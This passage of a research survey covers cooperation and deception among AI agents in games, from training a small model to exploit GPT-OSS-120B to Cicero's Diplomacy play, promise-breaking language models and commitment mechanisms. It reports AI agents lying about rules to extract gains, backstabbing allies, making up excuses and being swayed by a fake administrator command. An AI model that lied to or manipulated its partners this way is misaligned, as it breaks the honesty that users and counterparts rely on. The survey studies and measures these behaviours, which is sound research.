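Every trained agent in these tests played with partners from its own training run, so 41.6 is a self-play score. The concert game is a reason to test agents from separate runs together, though they should have less trouble coordinating in Trust-and-Split, because its roles are symmetric and its most efficient arrangement is also fair.

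### Training an agent to exploit a fixed partner

An agent that withstands the greedy partners its designers chose may still have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. A tougher test is to freeze the agent and train a new one against it, rewarding the new agent only for its own points. The amount the new agent learns to extract directly measures how exploitable the frozen agent is.

Piche and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, which they ran at its low reasoning setting. The newcomer was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It played poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps its reward began to rise while the larger model's fell.

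Some of the gain came from lying about the rules. For example, if both players have said what they hold, and GPT-OSS-120B has rock while the learner has scissors, the learner asserts that scissors beat rock, so the coins are worth more to it and its partner should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with such claims. In the exchange the researchers examined, it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be deceiving it. Agents from the same kind of training had told the truth to partners that always claimed everything, but here a false statement changed what the partner did, and the learner discovered that lying increased its reward.

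A single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, led to the same kind of exploitation after about 150 steps. The run took roughly 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost about 300 dollars in access fees, so a small firm or a hobbyist could carry out this sort of attack.

The newcomer learned to cooperate with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent because the agent retaliated against greed, which made cooperation the most profitable choice. This is stronger evidence than the table of match-ups, because the newcomer was free to search for weaknesses and had a selfish reason to do so. Still, the comparison is between an agent trained extensively on this game and general-purpose models that were not trained on it and were not allowed to think for long. A cleverer attack might also succeed where this one learner failed. Piche and colleagues say they tested robustness by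 experiment and offer no worst-case guarantee.

### What the method depends on

Piche and colleagues succeeded with Advantage Alignment only on Qwen 2.5. When they trained Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, with the same settings, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and the model began producing malformed text. They did not retune the settings, so the failure may be due more to the delicacy of the training than to limits on what Olmo 3 could learn.

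Their games have only two players, but the method extends to more. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula that adds a separate term for every other agent. Reciprocity may be harder in a group, however. With two players, only the other player can be responsible for a defection, and punishing them affects no third player, whereas the fines in Harvest greatly reduce the whole group's gains.

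Training also requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards. In self-play these are available because the developer owns both copies. Once trained, the agent sees only what any player would see. But if agents from rival firms are to keep learning from each other, secrecy is an obstacle, as it is for LOLA.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible way around this. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action, then estimates the partner's value for the result by looking up how much it would value that result with the roles reversed. It adds this estimate, weighted by α, to its own value. If Bill expects Rose to cooperate whatever he does, cooperating is worth 2 + 2α to him and defecting is worth 3 + 0α, so he cooperates when α is above 1/2. A second, hostile policy subtracts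 the partner's estimated value, and the agent switches between the two policies according to how cooperative its partner has been. One such agent could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

Morri and colleagues tested this in small two-player games, without language models. They also require both players to have the same actions and the same ordering of outcomes. If a buyer and a seller care about different things, such as price and delivery date, the buyer cannot learn what the seller wants by imagining itself as a seller.

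### Shaping a partner into losing

Opponent shaping need not lead to cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models to influence how their partners learn, with a method called ShapeLLM. A shaping agent and an independent learner play five consecutive 20-round games. The learner updates its policy after each game, while the shaping agent updates only after all five. The shaping agent's prompt also includes a running count of everything that has happened so far. It can therefore learn to accept a poor result early if that changes the learner's policy in a way that raises its own payoffs later.

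In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Two independent learners ended up with 1 each. When a shaping agent took the place of one learner, it got 3.96 and its partner got 0.10. The shaping agent at first cooperated often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly stopped cooperating itself.

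Game theorists call a milder version of this "extortion". In the simplified game used to explain LOLA, suppose Bill copies Rose's cooperation 60% of the time and otherwise defects. If she always cooperates, she averages 1.2 and he averages 2.4. She would get only 1 by defecting, so she accepts the unequal deal. Such extortion cannot push a sensible partner below the payoff from mutual defection, because the partner could always defect. Garcia Segura and colleagues' learner ended up far below that level, so it must have learned a policy that served its own interests badly.

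The shaping agent also won nearly every round of a game of matching coins, which is pure conflict, and got the better outcome in Chicken, earning 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01. In a Stag Hunt, it led both players to hunt the stag, and each earned 3.96, compared with 1.30 when both learned independently. When the researchers raised the shaping agent's own reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma until cooperating together was its best outcome, its partner learned to cooperate too and earned 2.86. But when they rewarded the shaping agent with the sum of both payoffs, it learned to cooperate while its partner defected, much like the summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split.

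These experiments used one small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each action was a single word or letter, so the agents could not argue or lie. The experiments still reveal a gap in the evidence on Advantage Alignment. Piche and colleagues froze their agent before training a newcomer against it. If an agent keeps learning from its partners during use, they have a chance to shape it, and this has not been tested for agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

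In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues study what happens when both sides can shape each other. They trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Half the games were against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out during the game and adjust.

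An agent that adjusts to its opponent can be extorted, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of one learned to extort it. But when two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pressured the other into cooperating more. Agents trained on the full mixture learned to cooperate through independent learning, with no shaping term. When the researchers removed the random strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents went back to defecting.

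This limits what we can conclude from Piche and colleagues' first result. Independent learning made language models greedy when they trained against themselves, and adding earlier versions of themselves as partners did not help, but a more varied set of partners might have. We can't tell from Weis and colleagues' experiments whether varied partners would help large models that negotiate in words, because the agents in those experiments had only two moves and couldn't talk.

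### Haggling with hidden limits

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies private information in a more familiar setting, where two language models bargain over everyday goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller has a minimum, and a deal is always possible. In some trials, one side knows both limits while the other knows only its own limit and a range for its partner's.

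Five models took part, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also graded the better-informed side's honesty on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means full openness even against its own interests. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The exact grades should be read with some caution because the judge was one of the models being tested.

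The dishonesty brought no advantage. The side with less information took between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade, the opposite of what theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the less-informed side tended to open with an ambitious price, and its partner then moved toward that price. In realistic negotiations between models, however, *PieArena* (2026) found that models which lied more than their counterparts tended to take a somewhat larger share. Lie rates ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 still negotiated competitively, so a model does not have to lie often to do well.

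Untrained models also have the opposite fault. According to *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), they often accept bad offers within a few turns, reveal their private price limits or exceed their budgets to secure a deal. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to reward models during training for the money they make.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained language models to negotiate, the models struck better deals but became less honest. When buyer and seller were trained together, the seller gained more than the buyer, and their total gains fell below those of the untrained models. In this game the two sides share the full gains whenever they agree on a price, so the loss came from negotiations that ended without a deal.

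Both studies found that training on private reward reduces what the players gain together, but their findings on honesty differ, probably because lying has different effects in the two games. A seller who overstates the cost of rice may get a higher price as long as the buyer still listens to some extent, whereas the greedy players in Trust-and-Split had stopped responding to each other's messages. It also matters that Trust-and-Split reveals the hands after every round, because a buyer who never learns the seller's true limit cannot punish a lie about it.

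Recognising an untrustworthy partner is also not enough to ensure better agreements. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes a negotiation game for several players, one of whom secretly tries to prevent agreement. Each model estimates how much it trusts each of the others and carries those estimates from game to game. The models identified the saboteur within a few games, but this did not significantly improve their agreements without explicit guidance, and only some models improved with it. The study prompted its agents and did not train them to act on their estimates. Advantage Alignment trains that step directly, by teaching an agent to change how it treats a partner according to how that partner has behaved.

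## Diplomacy: honesty and betrayal when promises do not bind

In Trust-and-Split, an agent that catches its partner lying has nobody else to deal with. The board game Diplomacy has seven players, so the victim of a betrayal can look for new allies and turn against the traitor. Kraus's program Diplomat was an early attempt to play it. Researchers have since used the game to study when AI agents keep their promises, and have found that even counting lies is difficult.

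### How the game works

Each player commands the armies and fleets of one European power and wins by capturing 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another unit, including another player's, to help it overcome resistance. The seven powers start roughly equal, so a player usually needs another's support to advance. Only one player can win outright, but two who help each other can both grow at the expense of the other five.

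Nothing said in the negotiations is binding. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which England offers to support a German fleet into Sweden, and Germany agrees. When the orders are revealed, the German fleet may instead be attacking England in Norway. No rule punishes Germany for this, and England cannot respond until the next turn.

### Agents that make and break pacts

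Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, replaced conversation with formal pacts about the coming turn. They took agents that had learned to play without talking, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning, stopped training them, and added two ways to negotiate. In the first, players could agree only to peace, which barred each side from attacking the other's units and supply centres. In the second, players proposed exact moves for both sides, and a pact took effect only if both players chose it over their other offers.

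An agent judges a pact by simulating what might happen next turn with and without it and estimating each side's chance of winning in each case. It prefers the pact with the highest product of the two sides' gains, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose two players each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A pact that raises their chances to 13% each scores 3 × 3 = 9, and one that raises them to 14% and 12% scores 4 × 2 = 8, so the agents prefer the first pact, which splits the gains evenly.

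When pacts were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones with exact-move pacts, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace pacts. Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break their pacts. One kind of deviator ignored its pacts. A more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep the pact and looked for the move that best exploited this. This more sophisticated kind won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their pacts.

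The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused all further dealings with anyone who had broken a pact with them. Others punished the deviator for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised

own chance of winning − α × the deviator's chance of winning.

With α at 1, the value used in the experiments, an agent will give up one percentage point of its own chance of winning if that lowers the deviator's chance by more than one point. Refusing to deal with deviators greatly reduced the advantage of breaking pacts. Punishing them reduced it further, and when most players were punishers, deviators won less often than punishers did.

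These deviators broke pacts for even the slightest gain, which provoked retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a more patient deviator, which keeps every pact until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is small enough. They tuned both thresholds for play against six punishers.

| | Peace pacts | Exact-move pacts |
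|---|---|---|
| Pacts the patient deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Its wins in those games | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a punisher, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The last row is a better guide to how much betrayal helped than the deviator's high win rate in games with a betrayal, because the deviator waited until its opponents were weak before betraying them. If every game has a winner, a 1.7% advantage amounts to about one extra win in 400 games. Part of this gap may be luck, since the researchers ran only somewhat more than 40,000 games at each setting and reported the best setting.

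Punishment makes betrayal much less profitable, but the threat stops working once the other players can no longer carry it out. Diplomacy has no fixed last round from which cooperation could unravel, but a player can often tell when its victims have become too weak to retaliate.

Unlike a player who punishes a permanent defector in the prisoner's dilemma, a punisher in Diplomacy gives up some of its own chance of winning to hurt the deviator, and the other players share the benefit. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of punishers is only close to an equilibrium. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking pacts themselves.

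Their agents also had an easier task than human players because everyone could see exactly what a pact required and whether a player had broken it. Promises in ordinary language are often vaguer.

### How Cicero ties its words to its plans

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates in English and combines a planner with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The planner predicts what every player will do and chooses Cicero's own move. It also picks the move that would help Cicero most from those the recipient of a message is likely to make. The language model then writes a message that fits both moves. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the move from its latest plan at the end of the turn.

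To train the language model, the researchers had to label about 13 million messages from human games with the moves each message was about. Players lie and change their minds, so the moves they made were not reliable labels. Instead, the researchers trained a separate model to predict moves from conversations, using only exchanges in which the players seemed to be telling the truth about their orders, and used its predictions as labels. In a test on 126 game situations, experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, before filters removed some of the bad ones. The figure was 76% for a language model that was not given the plan or the state of the board.

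Cicero does not classify incoming messages as true or false. It predicts the sender's moves from what people usually do after such a conversation and from what the sender stands to gain. In simplified form,

probability of move a ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Here τ(a) is how often people make move a after a conversation like this one, Q(a) is the move's value to the sender, and λ is the weight given to human habit. Suppose people break a certain kind of promise 10% of the time. If breaking it brings no gain, the predicted chance of a broken promise stays at 10%. It rises to 23% if the gain equals λ, and to 45% if the gain is twice λ. Cicero therefore rates a promise as less reliable when the sender would gain more by breaking it. It chooses its own moves by a similar rule with a smaller λ, so its past messages constrain it less than it predicts other players' messages will constrain them.

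In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people who had not been told that those games included an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they achieved these results by controlling Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", though they acknowledged that some messages contradicted its plans.

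### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Park, Goldstein and colleagues reject this description in *AI deception* (2024). In a 2023 preprint of the survey, they quote another claim by Cicero's makers, that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally, and give counterexamples from its games.

In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another game it agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

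These examples show that "never" is false, and the plot against England is hard to explain as a change of mind. They are weaker evidence for Park and colleagues' description of Cicero as "an expert liar", because a few selected exchanges cannot show how often it lied. Cicero's design also suggests how it could have made some of its false statements. The planner supplied moves only for the current turn, while a model that imitated people supplied those for later turns. Cicero could therefore sound sincere when it promised future moves that its planner had not chosen. The story about the girlfriend had nothing to do with moves, so tying messages to moves could not prevent it.

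Wongkamjan and colleagues measured broken commitments and successful persuasion in 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, knowing that a bot was present. Before each round of negotiation, the players entered the moves they were planning. A language-parsing program then extracted proposed moves from the messages. The researchers counted a broken commitment when a player committed to a move but did not order it, and a successful persuasion when a player ordered a move that another had suggested and that was not in the original plan.

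| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although it was less persuasive than the human players and apparently broke its word less often. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute its wins to strategy. In a separate set of 180 games, copies of Cicero played one another, and only three of the seven could communicate. With the best form of communication, those three gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than when they sent random messages, and the true effect could have been zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero's tournament win is therefore weak evidence that it negotiates well. Communication helped Kramár and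 colleagues' agents far more, perhaps because their first pacts were binding.

The comparison of broken commitments is less reliable. When the researchers checked a sample of messages, only 51% of those the program flagged contained a broken commitment, and the program missed 29% of actual cases. The difference between 0.8% and 1.5% could come from how people and Cicero phrase their messages. The program also checked only for specific moves, so it missed players who agreed to an alliance and then attacked.

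The people in these games labelled every message they sent as truthful, deceptive or neutral. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to one another (about 2%) as lies. They also marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as suspected lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people.

These suspicions were very unreliable. Among the 2,276 messages between people, recipients suspected 162 and were right in five cases. The same number of random guesses would have been right in about three. The higher suspicion of Cicero therefore shows that people distrusted the bot, but it is little evidence of whether the bot lied.

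### Lies, changed plans and silence

Part of the disagreement about Cicero arises because people use "dishonest" for several different things. Germany's dealings with England show how they differ.

| Germany's plan when it speaks | What it tells England | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Norway | It will move to Sweden | Attacks Norway | A lie and a broken promise |
| Move to Sweden | It will move to Sweden | Attacks Norway | A changed plan and a broken promise |
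| Attack Norway | It will move to Sweden | Moves to Sweden | A lie, but no broken promise |
| Attack Norway | Nothing about its move | Attacks Norway | Withheld information |

A lie and a change of plan can leave exactly the same messages and orders, differing only in what Germany planned when it spoke. A change of plan can also become deception if Germany promises sincerely, changes its mind, and then keeps quiet because England's mistaken support is useful. Wongkamjan and colleagues count any unannounced change as deception because the listener is misled either way. This makes sense for measuring harm to the listener, but it treats a player who had to defend against a surprise attack the same as one who planned a betrayal.

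Cicero's designers mainly tried to keep it from lying at the moment it spoke. It did not have to warn an ally when it changed a plan it had described. One of its filters also blocked messages that would reduce the expected value of its plan, such as telling a player which of their territories it was about to attack. Cicero could therefore describe its current plan truthfully in most messages and still betray players who relied on them.

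*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as an example of a program learning to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. This description is doubtful because Cicero's planner explicitly predicts the other players' moves, and its makers added the filter on purpose.

Withheld information is the hardest kind of deception to count because silence leaves no message to label. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve games between people, who labelled 842 of their 17,289 messages as lies. The researchers classed 286 of these as lies about moves and only 24 as withholding information, a count that leaves out players who said nothing.

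### Estimating who has a motive to lie

The 2025 study also tried to detect lies automatically. Its method calculates three quantities for any proposal using Cicero's value function, which estimates how good a position is for each player. "Bait" is how much the recipient would gain by accepting if the proposer kept its word. "Switch" is how much the recipient would lose if it accepted and the proposer broke its word. "Edge" is how much a proposer that intends to break its word gains when the recipient accepts.

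The trust game from the first section makes these easy to calculate. Suppose the trustee says, "Invest, and I will share."

- Bait: the investor gets 10 by investing and 6 by declining if the trustee shares, a difference of 4.
- Switch: an investor who invests gets 10 if the trustee shares and 0 if it does not, a difference of 10.
- Edge: a trustee that keeps everything gets 20 if the investor invests and 4 otherwise, a difference of 16.

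The offer deserves suspicion, but all three numbers would be the same if the trustee were honest, because they measure the opportunity and motive to deceive, not the intention. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on these numbers and the wording of the message. They tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. When the classifier called a message a lie, it was right 95% of the time, but this figure does not measure how many lies it missed.

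For comparison, the researchers asked a small Llama model to judge whether messages were deceptive, and it flagged nearly half of them. Even if it had caught every lie in the test set, at least five in six of the flagged messages would have been truthful.

### Language models at the table

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets language models play the full game without special training. In their main tests, the model under study played France against six copies of a small model called Devstral. To measure reliability, they followed four models through eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another compared them with France's next orders. They counted it as betrayal if France either failed to do what it had promised or acted against the promise.

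By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. Duffy and colleagues calculated these rates as a share of promises, so they cannot be compared with the rates of about 1% in the games with Cicero, which Wongkamjan and colleagues calculated as a share of all messages. How often models broke promises also depended heavily on the kind of promise.

| Promise | Share broken, across the four models |
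|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Defend or not attack | 19–49% |
| Join an attack | 60–78% |
| Support another unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much each promise would limit their strategy and break those that would restrict them most. A simpler explanation, that the models sometimes failed to write valid orders, could account for much of the pattern and probably accounts for some of the apparent betrayals. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas supporting a unit requires a correctly written order. The game software rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid, and Duffy and colleagues report that support orders were rare and often invalid.

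The judges were not fully consistent either. On 50 messages, GPT-4o judges set to different levels of randomness agreed 84% of the time. Because most messages fell into the same category, chance would have produced about 68% agreement. Since all the judges were the same model, they may also have made the same mistakes, which this check would not detect.

In another experiment, the researchers told a model playing Turkey how to win over six hostile players, for example by lying, apologising sincerely or appealing to fairness. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command changed the listeners' attitudes the most. The intention to lie came from the instructions, so nobody had to infer it from later moves. But all the listeners were copies of one small model, Mistral Small, and other models may be harder to fool.

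### Recording what an agent intends

Researchers can check a claim about a private fact against what the speaker knew, without a record of its intentions. In Trust-and-Split, they know this because the software deals the hands, and in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' haggling experiments, because the researchers set each side's price limit. But to call a promise a lie, an observer has to know what the speaker was planning when it made the promise. To call the promise broken, the observer also has to know what the speaker did.

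Park and colleagues define deception as a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs and serves some goal other than the truth. This definition avoids the question of intention, so it suits systems that may not have beliefs or intentions in the human sense. But because it describes general conduct, it cannot settle whether a particular statement was a lie. It may also be hard to apply to an agent like the patient deviator, which kept more than 99% of its pacts and saved its betrayals for moments that could decide the game. That agent would seem almost perfectly honest if evaluators only counted broken promises, so they also have to consider how much each betrayal harmed the victim.

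Each way of recording intention has a weakness. Players who label their own lies may mislabel them by mistake or out of embarrassment. Asking players for their moves before the negotiations, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did, records the original plan but misses any change made before a particular promise. Cicero calculates a new plan with every message, so its logs could in principle show the plan behind each promise about the current turn.

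A language model has no separate planner to consult. In Duffy and colleagues' software, each model keeps a private strategic diary, but the researchers calculated betrayal rates only from messages and orders. A diary could help distinguish lies from changes of plan, although Park and colleagues warn that the reasons AI systems give for their behaviour are often not the real ones. The software can also replay a single moment of a game many times, so researchers could repeatedly ask a model for its orders just after it makes a promise. If it chose to attack its new ally in nearly every replay, it was probably already going to attack when it made the promise.

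## Promises that bind: contracts, mediators and reputation

Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents gained most from pacts that the software enforced. These pacts are one kind of commitment device. A commitment can be unilateral, needing only the agent that makes it, or multilateral, taking effect only if everyone involved consents. It can also be unconditional, fixing what the agent will do, or conditional, making the agent's action depend on what others do or on some later event.

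| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | A driver locks the steering wheel | Bill binds himself to give his cap away if Rose gives hers |
| **Multilateral** | Two friends sign up to meet at a fixed place | A buyer and a seller agree that payment falls due on delivery |

Several unilateral commitments can work together like a treaty when each depends on the others. Some US states, for example, have passed laws that will award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have done the same.

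### Threats and promises

The full payoffs for Chicken, the earlier game of two drivers on a collision course, are as follows, with Bill's payoff first.

| | Rose swerves | Rose drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Bill drives on** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can commit, one equilibrium is for each to swerve half the time, which gives both an average of 0.75. If Bill locks his steering wheel, Rose has to swerve and gets only 0.5. His commitment prevents a crash, but it is also a threat. If both drivers have locks, deciding whether to lock becomes another game of Chicken, and they crash if both lock at once.

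In the prisoner's dilemma, Bill's commitment needs to be conditional, because Rose would exploit an unconditional promise to cooperate. But if each commits to cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments, so these commitments don't guarantee cooperation. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution by Kalai and colleagues (2010), in which each player's commitment depends on the other's commitment instead of the other's action, but players must reveal their commitment strategies, or even their source code, to one another.

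### A contract for the cap game

A contract with payments avoids this circularity. Suppose Bill and Rose agree that if only one of them defects, the defector pays the cooperator an amount t.

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **Bill defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If she defects, he gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When t is above 1, he does better to cooperate in both cases, so cooperation is strictly dominant. Both players should want to sign the contract, because each gets 2 with it and 1 without it, and neither has to pay t if both play their best moves.

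*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses this example with t at 1.5 and extends the idea to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract, in which payments can depend on the state and on everyone's actions. If all the agents accept, the payments are added to their rewards for the rest of the game. If any agent refuses, the agents play the original game.

Payments matter most where one agent has to do unrewarded work. In the game Cleanup, described earlier, cleaning the river earns nothing, so no selfish agent would sign a contract that only obliged it to clean. But an agent that wants to pick apples can offer a fee for every polluted square that another agent cleans. Voluntary gifts would not have the same effect, because the apple picker gains nothing by paying once the river is clean, so the cleaner has no reason to expect a reward.

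Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents observe everything and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' at every point in the game, even points the players never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat to refuse to clean even under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile.

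The proof also shows who gets the benefit. An agent will reject any contract that leaves it worse off than playing without one, so the most a proposer can get is

highest total payoff − what the others would get without a contract.

In the cap game this is 4 − 1 = 3. Bill can get it by proposing the contract above with a signing fee of 1, paid by Rose. She then ends up with 2 − 1 = 1, the same as if she refused, and he gets 3. The outcome is efficient, but the proposer takes the entire gain.

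The researchers tested whether agents could learn to use contracts by training groups of two, four and eight on the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic simulation. They report that their training method, MOCA, came close to or outperformed a single controller that chose every agent's action to maximise the group's total reward. A fully trained controller should be impossible to beat, so where MOCA did better, the controller probably had not finished learning.

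### Learning to commit without payments

Changing agents' rewards is not always feasible, so Zhu and colleagues let agents bind their actions instead. At each step of their game, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent is free to choose any action.

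If Bill proposes to defect while Rose proposes to cooperate, she would get 0 by committing but can get 1 by declining and defecting. She declines, and both get 1. If both propose to cooperate, both do better by committing, and each gets 2. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, although mutual defection remains one.

To help agents find the better equilibrium, the researchers had each one learn how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit, using the others' actual policies or estimates of them. In some versions, they also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if it acted independently. This penalty makes agents consider others' interests when proposing, so the agents in these versions are not purely selfish, though each can still refuse a plan.

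In the prisoner's dilemma, Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it. Independent learners ended in mutual defection, and so did agents trained with MOCA using its developers' code. Zhu and colleagues attribute MOCA's failure to not having a hand-picked set of contracts for this game. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, so the comparison is weak evidence that contracts are harder to learn in general. But it suggests that MOCA's success depends on how the designer limits the contracts on offer.

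Some agreements need more than one step. In another game, if only one player gives way, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. If both or neither give way, each gets 0, so no single-step plan benefits both. When agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns giving way, which brings each an average of 0.5 a step.

The method also worked for groups of up to ten in a public goods game, where agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time. This is probably in large part because the plan took effect only if everyone committed. Suppose each of ten players can put 1 into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If all contribute, each gains 0.5. If only nine contribute, they still gain 0.35 each, and the player who refused gains 1.35. Outside the experiment, the nine would be tempted to go ahead anyway, and anyone who foresaw this would refuse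 to join. The commitment device removes the temptation to refuse because a single refusal cancels the whole plan.

### Four mechanisms for language models

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares several such arrangements on language models. It uses four social dilemmas, two of which are the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game from the first section. The third is a public goods game like the one above, with three players who each get 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. The fourth is a small Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both get the lower number, and whoever named the higher one then loses 2 points to the other.

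The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, ran every possible match-up three times, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

Without any mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly always. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies (Li and Shirado; Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) which found that reasoning models cooperate less than others. In CoopEval, however, Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all models partly on text produced by reasoning models. The instructions may also matter, because defecting is the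 correct answer for a model told to maximise its own points in a single prisoner's dilemma. These results are therefore little evidence of what the models would do for a user who also cared about the other side.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time.

With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator immediately gains 1. If the partner then defects for the three rounds in which that defection is visible, the player loses 1 in each. Weighted by the chance of reaching each round, the total loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95, which is more than the gain from defecting.

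In games with reputation, players change partners every round but can see each new partner's record. One version shows only the partner's own recent games. The other also shows the earlier games of the partner's opponents, which helps players interpret a defection. If Rose defected against someone who had cheated others, she may have been punishing that person, and punishing her for that would make everyone less willing to punish cheating.

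Players can let a mediator act for them according to a public plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is for the mediator to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.

| | Rose delegates | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Bill cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
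| **Bill defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and he does better if Rose delegates too. The mediator provides a conditional commitment that the two could not easily make on their own.

**Contracts.** Players can agree to attach payments to each action, as in the cap game. For both mediation and contracts, every model designs a proposal, the models vote for the proposals they approve of, and the one with the most votes goes forward. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs it.

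### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and some other outcome that every player prefers. The players can then reach the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts. The same holds under repetition and the fuller version of reputation if play is likely enough to continue.

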